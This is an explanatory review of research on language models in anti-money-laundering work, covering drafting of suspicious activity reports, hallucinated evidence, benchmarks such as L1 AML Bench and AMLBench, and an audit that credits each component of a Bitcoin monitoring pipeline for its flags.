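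The separate analysis modules did better, with ratings from 3.50 for transaction analysis to 5.00 for spotting unusual locations. The paper describes the 5.00 as "perfect accuracy", but it means only that every individual score was the highest available. Time saved got the lowest of the nine ratings. Time was also the problem with the single prompt, so it's not clear how far the more elaborate system solved it.

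The paper does not give the number of drafts and has no control group of investigators writing narratives by hand, yet its authors say in the abstract that the system is faster and more accurate than traditional methods. They also thank an investigations team whose advice shaped the system. If the six raters came from that team, they were judging a system they had helped design.

A second, automatic evaluation uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare drafts with narratives that investigators wrote. The scores could have filled part of the gap, but the paper doesn't publish them and reports only that they were consistently high.

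Evidence of this kind is scarce across the field. In a survey of 49 works on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related areas, Gabani found only three multi-step investigation systems, one of which was Co-Investigator AI. None of the survey's 18 works on fraud and investigation gave a cost in dollars per decision. Gabani lists controlled measurements of reviewers' results as the evidence missing for the claim that such systems help reviewers. A bank could make such measurements by assigning the same cases to all its investigators, giving half of them a draft and the other half only the evidence. It would time both groups and have someone count the errors and omissions without knowing which narratives had started as drafts.

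### Evidence that the bank does not have

The most serious fault in a draft is citing evidence that doesn't exist. Software can make this mistake even without a language model, as Abolfadl (2026) found while building KONTOGRAPH, a research system that screens instant euro payments. He tested it on 1,562,860 simulated payments. The system writes a short explanation of each alert for use in a suspicious activity report, and one began "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)".

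The cause was a template that was used for two different kinds of explanation. KONTOGRAPH explains an alert by finding a change to the case that would have brought the score below the threshold. Some explanations remove particular payments. For the student, the explanation might be that there would have been no alert without the four wires, which an investigator can look up. Others change a summary figure. The alert might not have fired if she had passed on 40% of her deposits instead of 95%. That explanation names no payments, but the software put it into the same template, which counted the related payments and then listed them, so the count was zero and the list was empty.

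Abolfadl fixed this by making the software check the type of explanation before choosing the wording. For a summary figure, the software now writes that the explanation "is a statement about an aggregate indicator, not about any identified transaction" and that such a statement does not by itself identify conduct to report.

A reader would probably notice "0 related payment(s)". A language model given the same empty list and told to describe the related payments might write that the alert rests on "several related payments", an error that is much harder to spot. Abolfadl regards fluent text about missing evidence as a characteristic failure of automated reporting rather than a one-off bug. He doesn't say how many explanations had the fault.

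*Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), a study from a neighbouring field, gives some idea of how often language models make unsupported claims. Three models each wrote one report per case on the contents of phones in two cases. In one case, 125 of the 547 claims had no support in the evidence and three contradicted it. In the other, 38 of 48 had no support. The study covers only six reports, and phone data differs from bank data, but the models had much the same task of turning records into an account that investigators can rely on.

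Newer models can do much better. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) gave 230 financial research questions to 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They counted a claim as invented if nothing in the agent's log supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. The share of answers with at least one invented claim ranged from 0.9% to 47.0% across the combinations. The average share rose from 12.2% for the simplest questions to 19.6% for the most complex.

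Even a low error rate per claim can leave errors in many documents. In this study, at most 2.38% of any combination's claims were invented. If 1% of claims are invented and the errors are independent, the chance that a narrative with 30 claims contains at least one invented claim is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest share of answers with an invented claim, at 0.9%. But nearly 15% of its claims were true but had no support in its log, perhaps because they came from its training data. This may be harmless in a research answer, but it's a problem in a SAR because the bank has to keep documents that support its report. For example, a draft might say that the country receiving the student's wires is a common destination for mule money. Even if that's true, the investigator has no supporting document to put in the file unless an agent looked it up.

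Zhou and colleagues' definition would also miss many errors in a SAR. They count an invented claim only if outside evidence contradicts it, and no public source could show that the student received 41 transfers rather than 43. A bank has to compare the draft with its own records to find such errors.

### Narratives that explain a score

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses a language model to explain live alerts to analysts, but not to draft SARs. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for money mules in three stages.

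First, a gradient-boosting classifier scores each customer using 280 features, such as the ratio of money received to money sent over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. It was trained on 2,115 customers whom the police or the bank's analysts had already examined, plus others whom the researchers assumed to be innocent. Each week it scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts have time to investigate about 100 of them.

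The second stage uses a method called SHAP to work out why a score is high. SHAP divides the score among the features so that their contributions, added to a baseline, equal the score exactly. The contributions are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the customer is a mule. The student's score might start from a baseline of −1.6. Sending money on almost as fast as it arrives adds 1.9, the sudden rise in deposits adds 1.2, and the number of senders adds 0.7. The small size of the payments subtracts 0.2. The total is 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

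In the third stage, a language model receives the ten features with the largest contributions and writes a short list of red flags in plain language. Its instructions are to cite only those features and not to speculate. OCBC runs the model on its own hardware, so it doesn't have to mask customer data for an outside company.

The researchers compared three models on 20 alerts that analysts had confirmed as mules. Evaluators who didn't know which model had written each narrative scored them from 1 to 5:

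| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fit with known typologies | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usefulness to analysts | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and the fastest model. It was less complete than Qwen and raised fewer red flags per case, so an analyst who relied on it alone would miss some signals. The models' most common errors were exaggerating SHAP values, sometimes by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio between money in and money out. For example, a narrative that gave the rise in the student's deposits a contribution of 12 instead of 1.2 would make that one fact seem decisive.

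One of the two sample narratives in the paper seems to contain another kind of error. The model wrote that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggested that someone may be exploiting established accounts. The 32 years may well be the customer's age, since days since birth is the classifier's most influential feature overall. If so, the model would have mistaken the customer's age for the age of the account. Analysts confirmed that the customer was a mule, so the mistake, if it is one, did no damage there, but in a SAR it would be a false statement about the subject.

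In feedback sessions, analysts said the narratives made alerts easier to assess than the charts of SHAP values they had used before. They also liked that the narratives drew attention to signals they might not normally monitor. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the narratives saved time or reduced analysts' mistakes.

In the paper's main result, from one month of live alerts, three analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules rose from roughly 129 to 269. The classifier, which picks the customers before the language model writes anything, probably accounts for most of the improvement. But the narratives may have affected the figure too, because an alert counts as correct when an analyst confirms it, and the analyst has just read the language model's case that the customer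 is a mule. The model's instructions call for red flags but never for an innocent explanation. All 20 of the test alerts were real mules, so the comparison can't show how persuasive the narratives are when the customer is innocent.

A SHAP value also describes the classifier, not the customer's conduct. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) proposes removing any statement about a transaction or relationship from a SAR narrative unless the matching SHAP value is above a set threshold. That would stop a language model from inventing a suspicious transfer, but it would also remove true statements that the classifier gave little weight, possibly including the link between the student and the three others.

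### Requiring citations and changing the facts

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) instead ties each statement to the records. The method covers level-one review, where a language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating an alert. The software first collects a small set of evidence: the transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's policies and similar past cases. Each item has a code, which the model must cite for its claims. The model must also list the evidence against its conclusion and any missing evidence.

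For the student, the model might cite the four wires and her stated income as reasons to escalate. It would have to list her clean year as a customer among the reasons against. It might note under missing evidence that nobody has asked her what the payments were for. OCBC's instructions wouldn't produce either of the last two points.

A program then checks that every cited code exists and that amounts and dates match the evidence. If the model writes $12,600 where the records add up to $11,600, the program returns a description of the error and prompts the model for a new version.

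A model can cite evidence correctly without having used it to reach its conclusion. Torres and colleagues test for this by changing the case and running the model again. They may alter a fact that the model's explanation listed as important. If the student's payee became a hostel and the messages read "Lisbon trip", the recommendation should move towards dismissal. They use a separate set of rules or a simpler model to judge whether the change should affect the result. They may also remove a piece of evidence, and the model should then stop citing it and adjust its reasoning.

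The researchers ran the tests on synthetic data, mainly a public set of 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions modelled on the records of the bank Spar Nord. They compared the full method with two simpler versions:

| Measure | Model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and changed-fact tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that point to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited item supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
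| Rate of wrong amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Correct response when cited evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |

Most of the improvement in citations came from giving the model the evidence. The changed-fact tests improved the last measure more. The full method still failed that measure about a quarter of the time, because the model kept citing evidence that was no longer there or didn't change its reasoning as it should have.

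About 12% of sentences also lacked support from the item they cited, even in the best version. Checking that a code exists is easy, but a real policy can still be the wrong one for the case. It's a little odd that any false codes remained, because the researchers say the checking program rejects them in every version. Perhaps it stops after a few attempts at repair.

The full method caught 75% of the suspicious alerts, and 53% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. These results may not hold at a real bank, where files are messier than the summaries of past cases that the model used. The researchers generated those summaries because the public data contains no investigators' notes.

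Torres and colleagues leave SAR drafting for future work, but a bank could try the removal test on its own drafting agent. The bank would remove the three other students' records from the file and ask for a new narrative. If the agent still wrote that three other customers had paid the same account, it would be drawing on something other than the evidence, perhaps an old narrative in its memory.

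## L1 AML Bench: how often models handle an alert correctly

Bretton AI's L1 AML Bench uses 79 cases to test how language models handle level-one review, the first review of an alert. A well-written narrative is no use if the alert never gets past this stage. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports the results for 14 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models on the market.

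To pass, a model had to make the correct escalation decision and also produce an accurate, defensible record of the investigation. Randall names the five models with the highest pass rates:

| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |

The 14 models reached the same decision as human analysts in 65% of attempts, but also met the standard for the record in only 28%. Assuming every model made the same number of attempts, the nine models outside the table met both criteria in about 23% of theirs.

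The order of the top models is not very secure. With 79 cases, a score of 43% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, even if the cases are a random sample of real alerts. The gap between the two Gemini models amounts to two or three cases. (A score of 40% can't come from one attempt at each case, since 31 passes would round to 39% and 32 to 41%. Bretton probably ran the cases several times.)

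A pass rate doesn't measure how much crime a model catches, so it doesn't support Randall's conclusion that "at best, AI catches less than half". A model that escalated every suspicious alert would still have a pass rate of zero if it wrote a poor record each time.

### A right decision with a bad record

On average, the models made the wrong decision in 35 of every 100 attempts. In another 37 they made the right decision but left an inadequate record, and the remaining 28 passed. So more than half of the right decisions failed because of the record.

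For example, a model might escalate the student's alert, as an analyst would, but its record falsely states that she opened the account three weeks before the transfers and that the bank has already reported the foreign payee. The account is actually a year old. The record also leaves out the real grounds for suspicion, which are the 41 unrelated senders and how quickly the money left.

This counts as a success in the decision score, but the level-two investigator starts with two false facts, and one of them could end up in the SAR. The model's reasoning is also unlikely to work on the next case. It might close the alert on a mule whose account really is old and whose payee really is unknown.

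In *What 'bank-grade' agentic AI really means*, Bretton says an agent should leave an audit trail of every step, as Bretton's own product does. But a log of the student's case could be complete even if the model's explanation were false, so someone still has to check the model's stated reasons.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes stricter terms for an agent that reviews alerts. The agent's narratives must contain no invented facts, a "hard safety floor" that applies however good its decisions are. The agent may recommend outcomes but not close cases, and an analyst must approve every outcome.

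Good records don't guarantee good decisions either. In the best version of the method that Torres and colleagues tested, nearly every citation pointed to a real item, but the F1 score for escalations was only 0.62. F1 combines precision, the share of escalated alerts that were suspicious, with recall, the share of suspicious alerts that the model escalated:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

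F1 reaches its maximum of 1 only if the model escalates every suspicious alert and nothing else.

### How much of the 65% is skill

A level-one decision has only two outcomes, close or escalate, so a model can often get it right by luck. If the analysts closed 65% of Bretton's cases, a program that closed every case without reading it would also match them 65% of the time. Randall doesn't say what share the analysts escalated, so it isn't clear how far the average model beat that program.

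In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues at SCB DataX (2026) gave seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, a text description of a network of synthetic payments and asked them whether a transaction was part of laundering. On one of the two test sets, with no worked examples in the prompt, six of the models each caught at least 97.8% of the illicit transactions.

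The models flagged nearly every transaction. A third of the transactions in the test set were illicit, so flagging every transaction would give a precision of 33.3%. The models' precision was between 31.6% and 34.1%. In the full data, only 0.12% of transactions are illicit, so flagging everything would produce about 800 false alarms for each correct one.

The models' errors were partly due to faulty prompts. The prompts never marked which transaction to judge, and in 324 of the 3,753 cases they left that transaction out of the network. Nitarach and colleagues have since prepared corrected prompts but haven't tested a language model on them. Any benchmark can have faults like these, and a pass rate alone doesn't reveal them.

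### Where the decisions went wrong

For 11 of Bretton's 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions were errors of judgment rather than errors in the data. A model would make a data error if it wrongly totalled the student's deposits at $1,160 and closed the alert because the amount is small. If it got the total right and noticed that the money went abroad within two days, but still concluded that she was organising a trip, that would be an error of judgment.

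For those 11 models, perfect data would have prevented at most 30% of the wrong decisions. Clearer instructions might prevent more. For instance, a bank's policy could allow reviewers to accept an innocent explanation only if something in the file supports it, such as a payment message that mentions the trip.

Eight of the models missed needed escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity. Nitarach and colleagues saw the opposite, so whether a model tends to close alerts or flag them probably depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model. Missed escalations are the more worrying error because they end in closed alerts.

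The balance between the two errors would also change at a real bank. Suppose 30 of the 79 cases deserved escalation, and a model wrongly closed ten of those and wrongly escalated nine of the other 49. At a bank with 10,000 alerts, only 300 of which deserved escalation, the same error rates would produce 100 wrongly closed alerts and nearly 1,800 wrongly escalated ones.

The average pass rate fell to 13% on cases with ten or more counterparties, the people and firms on the other side of a customer's payments. The student has 42 counterparties, counting the foreign payee. Many money mule cases would fall into this group, because a common sign of a mule is a large number of unconnected people paying into the account.

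### How firm the correct answers are

L1 AML Bench counts a decision as correct if it matches the human analysts' decision. Randall doesn't say whether the cases came from real bank files, how many analysts reviewed each one or how often they agreed. Some of the models' errors of judgment could therefore be reasonable disagreements, or mistakes by the analysts.

*Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) studies how to combine the decisions of several reviewers, treating each decision as noisy, and applies its method to a real AML operation. If each analyst has an 85% chance of being right about an alert, and their errors are independent, two analysts will agree only about 75% of the time. Even a perfect model would match a single analyst on only 85% of alerts, so the average model's 65% would be 20 points, rather than 35, below the best possible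 score.

Asking more people usually gives a firmer answer. In the method that Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis analyse, reviewers vote one at a time, without seeing earlier votes, until one answer leads by a set margin, δ. If each vote has a probability *p* of being right, the odds of a right vote are φ = *p*/(1 − *p*), and the chance that the final answer is right is

φ^δ / (1 + φ^δ)

When *p* is 80%, φ is 4. Requiring a two-vote lead then gives the right answer 16/17 of the time, or 94%, after an average of about three votes.

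But the same formula means extra votes make things worse when most reviewers are wrong. The researchers tested it on 108 images that 39 people had labelled. Most people gave the wrong answer on about a third of the images. For one image that 36% of people got right, the formula gives a 24% chance of a correct final answer with a lead of two votes and 15% with a lead of three. If a laundering scheme looks innocent to most analysts, a larger panel will be more likely to judge it innocent.

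*RiskTagger* (2025), a study of an agent that labels cryptocurrency accounts, also settled its reference answers by majority vote, because of the "contextual and subjective nature of money laundering". The agent and the human reviewers chose the same risk level, out of four, for 95 of 113 accounts (84%). That is well above Bretton's 65%, but both rated 45 of those 95 accounts as no risk, and these may have been easy to recognise.

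All 14 models failed the same 24 of Bretton's 79 cases. If each model had an independent 28% chance of passing each case, all 14 would fail a given case about 1% of the time, or less than one case in 79. The models have trouble with the same cases, so a bank can't assume a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

Some of the 24 cases may be difficult. In others, the file may lack a fact the model needed, or the analysts' answer may be wrong. Bretton could check by giving the cases to new analysts who hadn't seen the original answers. If they also disagreed with those answers, the cases would be a poor test of the models.

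### Who grades the record

The 28% also depends on what the grader counts as a defensible record, and Randall doesn't say who did the grading. An automatic grader might give a record credit for sounding like an investigation.

Nitarach and colleagues ran a simple automatic check on 1,000 model outputs, searching the written reasoning for mentions of several transaction features, typologies and structural signs, such as money gathering in one account before spreading out. The reasoning passed in 84.5% of the outputs with a right answer and 56.2% of those with a wrong one. The check couldn't detect whether the payments supported the reasoning.

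Human graders also had trouble. Three people assessed 28 outputs and barely agreed on one step, whether the reasoning identified the right structural signs. Their kappa was 0.10, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Bretton's standard may be much clearer, but a second team of graders could still get a figure noticeably different from 28%.

### Bare models, finished products and Bretton's interest

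Randall's table lists general-purpose models, not compliance products. A product adds the bank's own policies, checks on the output and software for fetching records, and these could raise the pass rate considerably. The results also depend on the tools Bretton gave the models, which Randall doesn't describe. A model that couldn't look up who else pays the foreign account would miss the three other students, however well it reasoned.

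Some of the strongest models available by December 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are also missing from the top five. Either they scored no higher than 33% or Bretton didn't test them. Randall doesn't name the other nine models, so it's unclear which.

*Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports an earlier test of decisions alone. Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading AI providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The best models got about a third of the risk ratings wrong, close to the 35% of decisions that the average model got wrong in Bretton's test. The comparison is limited because a risk rating isn't an escalation decision, and a scenario written for a test is usually tidier than a bank's file.

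Bretton has a commercial interest in the results. *AI-native financial crime operations* describes its service, in which AI agents and experienced investigators complete investigations for banks. The company has raised $75 million, according to its page *AI-native managed services for AML*. Low scores for models used on their own help Bretton make the case for its service. Lawrence points out the models' mistakes but also calls AML investigations "a natural fit for AI."

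The scores may still be right, and a vendor that only wanted to promote AI would hardly have published them. But Randall doesn't report how Bretton's own product does on the same 79 cases, and a bank considering the product needs that result, preferably from outside graders.

### AMLBench: tracing stolen cryptocurrency

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) is a public test that measures the investigative work in more detail. It uses 24 real cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025, with about 5.05 million transfers recorded on the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a shared public ledger where anyone can see each transfer but not who owns the accounts.

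The agent starts with a few known transfers, 14 on average, and has to work out where the money came from and where it went. It can look up an account's payments, search for transfers by date or asset, and ask for possible links, such as those between a deposit and the smaller payments the thief split it into. It reads the results and chooses the next query, for up to 50 rounds. It then submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the case.

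Fu and colleagues compare the agent's final list of transfers with labels from two earlier studies of cryptocurrency laundering. Precision is the share of submitted transfers that match the labels, and recall is the share of labelled transfers that the agent submitted. They also measure coverage, the share of labelled transfers that appeared in the agent's query results at any point, and retention, the share of those that the agent kept in its final list.

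Their own agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, averaged 81% precision, 60% recall, 85% coverage and 69% retention. It usually found the right transfers, then left about a third of them out. The averages hide very different cases:

| Case | Labelled transfers | Submitted | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 45 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 8% | 94% | 100% |
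| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 17% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94% | 1% | 2% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

In the Bitpoint case, the agent found nearly all the relevant transfers but mixed them with hundreds that had no matching label. In the BadgerDAO case, all 189 relevant transfers appeared in its results, but it submitted only six transfers. Only one of the six was correct, and the agent had been given that one as its starting clue.

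In the largest cases, the agent stopped with most of the network unexplored. These failures barely affect the average recall of 60%, because it gives every case equal weight. Across all cases, the agent recovered about 12,000 of some 690,000 transfers, or less than 2%.

Some omissions were harmless. In one case, the agent saw 193 labelled transfers but left them out, and 192 of them were for zero. In another, it left out payments because the stolen money had mixed with other funds and it couldn't confirm the connection. An investigator might make the same choice, but it still lowers the recall score.

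Fu and colleagues also ran four models three times each on the Bybit case. GPT-5.6 Sol's queries returned slightly more of the relevant transfers than GPT-6 Astra's, but Sol included less than 5% of them in its list, while Astra included 52%. Both had precision above 90%, so a buyer who saw only that figure would think they were equally good.

For a bank, the results are most relevant to gathering evidence. An agent that can follow stolen funds through a chain of accounts could probably also find the three other students who pay the same foreign account. It might then leave them out of its final record, as the tested agent did with most of the BadgerDAO transfers. The bank could check for omissions by comparing that record with the agent's query results.

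AMLBench doesn't test the decision to close or escalate an alert. Every case begins with a known incident, so the agent never has to consider that nothing is wrong, and it has no customer profile to compare with the payments. The agent can also follow money from one Ethereum account to the next, whereas the student's bank can't see where the $11,000 goes after it reaches the account abroad.

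## An audit of which component makes the decision

A benchmark such as L1 AML Bench scores a system's output without identifying which component produced it. When several components handle the same alert, one can make the decision while another writes the explanation. For example, a fixed rule might flag the student because the foreign account has a high risk score, while a language model writes a paragraph about her 41 unrelated senders. An investigator who reads the paragraph would reasonably assume that she was flagged because of the senders.

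Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, audited one such pipeline, which monitors Bitcoin transactions. They found that a single rule accounted for nearly all of its flags, even though a language model assessed every case and cited regulations.

### The pipeline

The audit uses Elliptic++, a public dataset of about 203,000 Bitcoin transactions and 822,000 wallet addresses, which work roughly like account numbers (Elmougy and Liu, 2023, *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network*). About 2% of the transactions are labelled "illicit" and 21% "licit", meaning lawful. The rest are unknown. Elliptic, the company that supplied the original labels, hid the meaning of its transaction features to protect its intellectual property (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026, *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*). A language model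 therefore gets mostly numbers without names, whereas a bank's agent would get amounts, dates and payment messages.

Each case goes through seven components:

| Component | What it does | Equivalent in the student's case |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction detector | Gives the transaction a risk score from 0 to 1 | Scores her wires |
| Wallet model | Scores every wallet linked to the transaction | Scores the foreign account |
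| Investigator agent | Looks up the transaction and its neighbours with a limited number of tool calls | Finds the three other students |
| Compliance agent | Retrieves clauses from six regulatory documents | Finds guidance on money mules |
| Judge | A language model that reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction score, and decides whether to flag | Decides whether she looks like a mule |
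| Gate | Cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it | Cancels the flag if the guidance doesn't support one |
| Wallet rule | Flags the case if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90 | Flags her because of the foreign account's score |

The wallet rule runs last and ignores the judge's verdict, so it can flag a case that the judge has cleared. A flagged case can become a SAR only if the transaction score is also at least 0.70. The judge is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

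### Replacing one output and running the case again

Chaughule and colleagues test whether a component matters by replacing its output with what the rest of the pipeline would receive if the component were switched off. A disabled judge abstains, a disabled gate lets every flag through, and a disabled rule never fires. They then rerun the case with the investigator's original evidence and check whether the decision changes.

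This simple test fails when two components, such as the rule and the judge, would each have flagged the case. If the researchers switch off either one, the other still flags it, so each looks as if it made no difference.

Shapley credit, a method from game theory for dividing the result of joint work, gets around this by trying every combination. (The SHAP method that OCBC uses applies the same idea to the features of a score.) Let v(S) be the probability of a flag when only the components in a set S are running. With n components in total, the credit of component i is

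φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is the difference that switching on i makes. The first is a weight. If the components were switched on one at a time in a random order, it would be the chance that exactly those in S came before i.

Suppose the pipeline has only a judge and a rule, and both would certainly flag the student. With neither running, the probability of a flag is 0. With either or both running, it is 1. Each weight is ½, so the judge's credit is

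½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

and the rule's is the same. Now suppose that the judge flags her in only 40% of reruns, while the rule always does:

- judge: ½ × (0.4 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.2
- rule: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.8

The credits add up to 1, the probability that the full pipeline flags her. If the judge never flagged her, its credit would be 0 and the rule's would be 1. An auditor would learn nothing about the judge's reasoning from that result, because it follows from the arithmetic alone.

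Credit can also be negative. If the judge always flags a case, the gate always cancels the flag and no rule fires, the judge gets +½ even though none of its flags leave the pipeline, and the gate gets −½.

Shapley credit averages over combinations of components, so it doesn't explain what happened in one particular run. To explain a single run, Chaughule and colleagues use the degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other components that would have to behave differently before the component being scored made a difference.

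The degree of responsibility and the Shapley credit can disagree. In one variant of the pipeline, the researchers added a rule that clears a flag if every linked wallet has a low score. In some runs the gate had already cancelled the flag, so the new rule's degree of responsibility was zero. It still got a Shapley credit of −1/6, because it would have cleared the flag if the gate had been off. A bank needs the degree of responsibility to explain to an examiner why it closed the student's alert, but the Shapley credit is more useful for deciding whether the judge is worth paying for.

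### What produced the flags

The main test has 120 cases. Eighty are licit transactions. The other 40, which the researchers call hard cases, are transactions linked to a wallet labelled illicit, but only eight of them are themselves illicit.

| Cases | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 licit transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

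The pipeline flagged a case with an average probability of 0.587, and the wallet rule accounts for 0.554 of that, or about 94%. This is a share of a net total, in which the gate's negative credit offsets most of the judge's positive credit. If the credits were totaled by absolute value, the rule's share would be 73%, still far more than any other component's.

All of the judge's credit came from false alarms on licit transactions, most of which the gate cancelled. The judge flagged none of the 40 hard cases.

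A component can receive high credit and still be wrong. The wallet rule fired on 31 of the 40 hard cases, but only four of those were illicit transactions. The pipeline also flagged nearly half of the 80 licit transactions.

One reason is that the rule scores wallets, while the labels in question belong to transactions. Elliptic++ labels a wallet illicit if it takes part in any illicit transaction, even if its other payments are lawful. A bank would have the same problem if it flagged everyone who paid the student's foreign account, including the account holder's tenants. Malik (2026), in *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?*, used the same dataset to build two review queues, one from transaction scores and one from address scores. When reviewers had time for 1% of addresses, the two queues shared only about half their addresses on average over ten periods.

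The wallet model is also weak. Its F1 score for illicit wallets is 0.28, though that may be normal for a fair test on this data. Liang and colleagues found that a standard model's F1 for illicit addresses fell from 0.846 to 0.291 once they kept future information out of its training and features.

Chaughule and colleagues then ran the pipeline on 74 later transactions that had no close links to wallets from the wallet model's training period. They deliberately chose difficult cases, all of which the detector had scored below 0.5. The pipeline flagged 12 of the 26 illicit transactions (46%) and 18 of the 48 licit ones (37.5%). All 30 flags came from the wallet rule.

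Dividing 46% by 37.5% gives a likelihood ratio of 1.23, which measures how much a flag should change a reviewer's estimate that a case is illicit. If 10% of such cases were illicit, a flag would raise the probability to only 12%. The ratio's margin of error runs from 0.71 to 2.14, so the flags may have carried no information.

The data did contain a usable signal. A simple statistical model that combined ten features of the payment network reached a ratio of 3.19 on a larger set of late transactions, enough to raise a probability of 10% to 26%. The wallet rule alone reached 1.80 on the same set. The researchers call the model a proof of concept because it learned from only 56 illicit cases, but its result is a reason not to assume that a pipeline with more components will do better than a simple model.

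### A judge without a verdict

In the first runs, the judge's credit was misleading because the server cut off prompts that were too long, without an error message. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody had set this limit for the judge, so the server chose one.

When the researchers reran the 120 cases with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of them, but with 32,000 tokens it returned one every time. In a separate test with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off part of the judge's basic instructions, Llama 8B and the larger Qwen2.5 14B each gave no valid verdicts in 720 calls.

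The failure was easy to miss because the pipeline kept flagging cases. The wallet rule's credit was 0.497 with the short context, not much below its 0.554 with the full prompt, so someone watching the number of flags would have seen only a small drop.

A bank's longest files would be the first to exceed such a limit. The student's file, with 41 transfers, a year of history and records on three other customers, would be more likely to exceed it than a file about a single large deposit. A bank can guard against this by counting the judge's missing verdicts separately from its decisions not to flag.

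### When the judge follows the score

A risk score has a direct effect on the decision if a rule acts on it. It can also have an indirect effect by changing the judge's verdict, which then changes the decision. Because the pipeline is a program, the researchers could separate the two effects by giving one score to the rules and another to the judge.

The first test varied the score shown to the judge and kept the evidence the same. As the judge, Llama flagged nothing at a score of 0.1 or 0.3, 15% of samples at 0.5, and every sample at 0.7 or 0.9. Yet the probability of a final flag changed by only 0.037, because the gate cancelled nearly all of the judge's flags and the wallet rule decided the rest.

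The effect on SARs was larger. Raising the score given to the rules from 0.1 to 0.9, without changing the score given to the judge, increased the probability of a SAR by 0.32. Raising only the judge's score had no effect, because the rules block every SAR when their score is below 0.70. Raising both scores increased the probability by 0.41. The extra 0.09 arose because the judge cited different clauses when given the higher score.

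In these runs the evidence was mostly unnamed numbers, so following the score may have been sensible. The researchers therefore also tested judges on 28 readable cases, arranged in pairs and covering 14 typologies. Each pair differed only in the decisive facts, so one case broke a rule and the other didn't. For the student, one file might have blank messages and a private payee, while the other has the message "Lisbon trip" and a hostel as the payee.

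The researchers then attached the wrong score, giving 0.10 to the violating case and 0.90 to the compliant one. The deployed judge, Llama 8B, followed the wrong score in 96% of calls. Qwen 14B did so in 42% and Llama 3.1 70B in 16%.

Part of this was obedience. The pipeline's prompt tells the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score. The researchers also tried a neutral prompt that calls the score an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model flagged the same evidence at a score of 0.90 than at 0.10:

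| Model | Readable cases, pipeline prompt | Readable cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin cases, pipeline prompt | Bitcoin cases, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

On readable cases, a better prompt helped every model, and a larger model did better than a smaller one from the same family. On the Bitcoin cases, Llama 70B followed the score completely regardless of the prompt. Qwen 14B never flagged a Bitcoin case with the neutral prompt, so its zero isn't a sign of independence from the score.

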